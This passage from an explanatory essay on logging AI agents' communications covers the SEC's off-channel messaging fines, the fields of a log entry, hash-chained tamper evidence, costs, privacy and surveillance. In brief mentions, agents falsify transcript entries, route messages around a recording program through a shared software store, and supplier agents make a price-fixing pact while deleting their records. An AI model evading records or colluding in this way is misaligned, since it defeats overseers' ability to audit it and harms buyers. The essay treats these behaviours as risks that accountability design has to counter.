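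Until December 2027, an investigator looking into a recruitment system will depend largely on the records companies choose to keep or must keep under other laws. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that many mid-sized companies have record-keeping rules but cannot prove that the rules cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

### Private messaging at financial firms

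US securities rules show how a legal requirement to keep messages works in practice. Brokers generally have to keep communications about their business, including internal ones, for at least three years. But when staff discuss business on a private app, the firm usually has no copy.

Finance Magnates traces the wave of fines to December 2021, when JPMorgan paid $200 million over employees' use of WhatsApp and iMessage. In 2022, 16 Wall Street firms paid a combined $1.1 billion. The SEC counts 95 such actions since its 2022 financial year, with penalties totalling $2.3 billion. Carlton Fields' *SEC Penalties for Off-Channel Communications* lists the factors that determined how much a firm paid, including its size and the number of people and messages involved. Voluntarily reporting the violation reduced the penalty the most. In a later round, twelve firms paid more than $63 million, and one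 of them received a much smaller penalty because it had reported itself, according to A-Team Insight's *SEC Penalizes Twelve Firms for Recordkeeping Lapses, Totalling $63 Million in Fines*.

The SEC changed course under new leadership in 2025, but Holland & Knight (2025) reported that it declined to soften earlier settlements for firms that wanted the better terms others had since obtained. In its annual enforcement results, released in April 2026, the agency said the campaign's cases had identified no direct harm to investors and reflected a misinterpretation of the law. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reproduces the results in full. A month later the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, called the campaign "exactly how regulators should not act", according to The Bond Buyer's *SEC's Atkins criticizes off-channel comms enforcement* (2026).

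The criticism is partly right, because a missing message may have been harmless. But investigators need messages to find out whether anyone was harmed, so when the messages are gone, a lack of identified harm is weak evidence that there was none. The fines also appear to have changed behaviour. Experts quoted in *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* (Jarvis, 2025) said firms had improved their record-keeping and still felt pressure to comply.

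For AI agents, the main advantage of such a rule is that an authority would not have to prove the contents of an unrecorded message. Two suppliers could delete all records of a price-fixing agreement and still be liable for letting their agents use an unrecorded channel. The authority would still need evidence of the channel, such as network records or a witness. The SEC's reversal shows that the benefit also depends on whether officials think missing records are worth pursuing.

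As worded, the securities rules apply to messages connected with the business, so they seem to cover a message from a broker's agent to a client's agent. The fines concerned people, however, and do not settle how regulators would treat agents. On agents' records more generally, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a concept paper in which the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, a US government body, observes that companies did not design their audit systems for agents that delegate to one another. It names authentication, governance and proof that a sender cannot later deny as gaps.

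Credit decisions raise a similar problem. US lenders must give reasons for refusing an applicant. This requirement remains in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B, although the Bureau withdrew its guidance on it in May 2025. If several agents handle an application, one might fetch the documents, another assess them and a third combine the results. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality (2026)* reports that in a working financial deployment, none of the agent frameworks produced a sufficient record of each decision without extra software. Most of their logs were adequate for debugging, but a refused applicant needs to know the reason for the decision.

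### A useful log entry

Suppose the furniture maker's agent writes to a supplier, "We accept 10,000 hinges at $2.60 each, delivery on the 28th." A useful entry would contain the following fields.

| Field | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Purchasing agent 7, with its model and software version | Which system wrote the message |
| Receiver | The supplier's sales agent 2 | Who was meant to act on it |
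| Principal | The furniture maker; head of purchasing | Which company and person are answerable |
| Authority | Purchase mandate 118, valid until 31 March | Whether the agent was allowed to agree |
| Content | The full sentence, or its fingerprint | What the agent promised |
| Time | Sent at 09:14:07, logged at 09:14:08 | What each side knew at each point |
| Resulting action | Order 5531, for $26,000 | What the message caused |

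The entry refers to the mandate by number because the mandate contains the buyer's ceiling of $3.00. Someone checking the order can then read the entry without learning the ceiling. An auditor with permission to open the mandate can confirm that $2.60 was within the limit.

A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short value that a program calculates from a text. Changing a single character produces a different fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to find a second text with the same one. If the log holds only the fingerprint, the supplier can later produce the message and prove that it matches, but nobody can recover the message from the fingerprint once every copy has been deleted.

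Fingerprints of short, predictable messages need extra protection. A rival that knew everything except the price could calculate the fingerprint for each of the 81 prices from $2.20 to $3.00 and see which one matched. The furniture maker can prevent this by adding a long random number to the message before calculating the fingerprint and keeping that number secret until someone needs to verify the entry.

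A log can follow Kainan and Hershman's format and still omit important information. The session log must contain the name and version of the software that runs the agent, and a list of events with their times. The model's name, the session that started this one and the resulting change are optional. A separate signed statement must name an accountable owner but need not name a human reviewer. Neither document has to identify a message's recipient, which matters more for agents that bargain than for a single coding agent.

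### What chained fingerprints reveal

A company that controls its own log could change the price in an old entry. To make this detectable, the logging program can include each entry's fingerprint in the calculation of the next one:

fingerprint of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1),

where H is the function that calculates fingerprints. If someone changes entry 2 from $2.60 to $2.40, its fingerprint changes and no longer fits the one stored with entry 3. Removing entry 2 would also break the chain.

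The company could still recalculate every fingerprint from entry 2 onwards, which would take a computer almost no time, so somebody else must hold a recent one. If the furniture maker sends its latest fingerprint to an auditor every midnight, the auditor can detect any later change to previous days' entries. The auditor learns nothing about the messages from the fingerprint. The company could still alter an entry on the day it was made, so sending fingerprints more often gives better protection.

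The chain cannot show that a message was never recorded. If the agent sends a message at 09:20 and the program fails to record it, the 09:25 entry still correctly follows the 09:14 entry. The chain would also preserve false entries, such as those in the OpenAI agents' transcripts, in the same way as true ones. Kainan and Hershman make the same point about signatures.

Detecting a missing message takes evidence from outside the log. The supplier may have recorded it, or a network operator may have counted more messages than the log contains. A company can also route all its agents' messages through a program that delivers them only after recording them, and block every other connection. The agents would then need a way around the program to send an unrecorded message. OpenAI's agents found one in the shared software store.

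Kainan and Hershman's checkpoint adds an incentive to keep records, because the agent's work cannot proceed without them. The furniture maker could similarly refuse to pay for an order that has no matching log entry. This would work less well against the suppliers' pact, because each supplier could record its quotation to the buyer and leave out the conversation with its rival.

### Storage and reading costs

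Storing the text costs little. At 1 kB per entry, the furniture maker's 12,000 daily messages would take up about 4.4 GB a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Complete chains of thought and internal states take far more space, so a company might keep those only for high-risk work or for a short time. Chan and colleagues likewise suggest matching the level of detail to the risk.

Reading is the larger expense, because one day's messages take more than 33 hours to read. But the log is useful even if an overseer reads only part of it. A random sample of 1% would contain 120 messages and take 20 minutes to read. If a supplier's agent with the same traffic sent five messages a day about a price pact, one day's sample would have about a 5% chance of including at least one of them. Over 20 days, the chance would be about 63%. This assumes that the log contains the messages and the reader can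 recognise them. The full log would still be available if a buyer complained later.

### Personal data and trade secrets

A log gathers in one place information that was previously spread across many conversations. The AgentLeak experiments found that agents tend to share more personal data with each other than their tasks require, so an intruder who copied the log could learn more than from the finished work. Business customers have similar concerns about trade secrets. Chan and colleagues note that some AI companies offer these customers services that do not keep logs, although one such offer from Google allowed storage for 72 hours.

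Companies can reduce the danger by storing the fingerprints separately from the messages. An auditor could hold the fingerprints while the furniture maker keeps the messages encrypted on its own machines and has to produce them under a legal order. Personal details that are acceptable to lose as evidence, such as a customer's address, could go in a separate file that the company deletes earlier. That file should not include the reason an agent rejected a job applicant.

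### Surveillance

When agents handle people's shopping, correspondence and job applications, records of the agents' activity also contain information about those people. Chan and colleagues worry that governments or AI companies could use these records for excessive surveillance. They propose giving investigators only the information they need. A regulator studying how common agents are could receive totals, while one investigating a particular payment could request the relevant entries, including names. An independent adjudicator could approve such requests.

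A government can abandon limits on access more easily than limits on collection, because the records already exist. Compulsory logging is therefore much easier to justify for agents that negotiate between companies or decide on people's jobs and loans than for an agent that helps someone write private letters. For personal use, it seems better to leave the record with the owner, as *Right to History* proposes, even though some owners will delete it.

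### Advantages for large firms

Logging has fixed costs, which are higher per unit sold for small companies. If software and staff for a compliant log cost $50,000 a year, they add half a cent to the cost of each hinge for a supplier that sells ten million a year, and five cents for one that sells a million. The EU's amendment gives smaller firms simpler paperwork and lower penalties, but the law firm White & Case notes that it leaves many of the substantive requirements in place.

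Free tools could lower the cost. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free security certificates and helped make encrypted connections common. A similar organisation could issue agent identifiers, so that a small supplier would not have to rent an agent from a large AI company to access a marketplace. Free logging software would help too, though the supplier would still have to pay someone to protect the records and retrieve them when an investigator asks.

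Large AI companies could also gain from the contents of the logs. A company that runs agents for many hinge suppliers would hold offers and price floors as sensitive as the data RealPage collected from landlords. A rule requiring such a company to keep logs should therefore forbid it from using them for pricing or for training its models. Suppliers could reduce the risk further by keeping the readable messages themselves and giving the AI company only the fingerprints, provided they run the agents on machines whose data the AI company cannot read.
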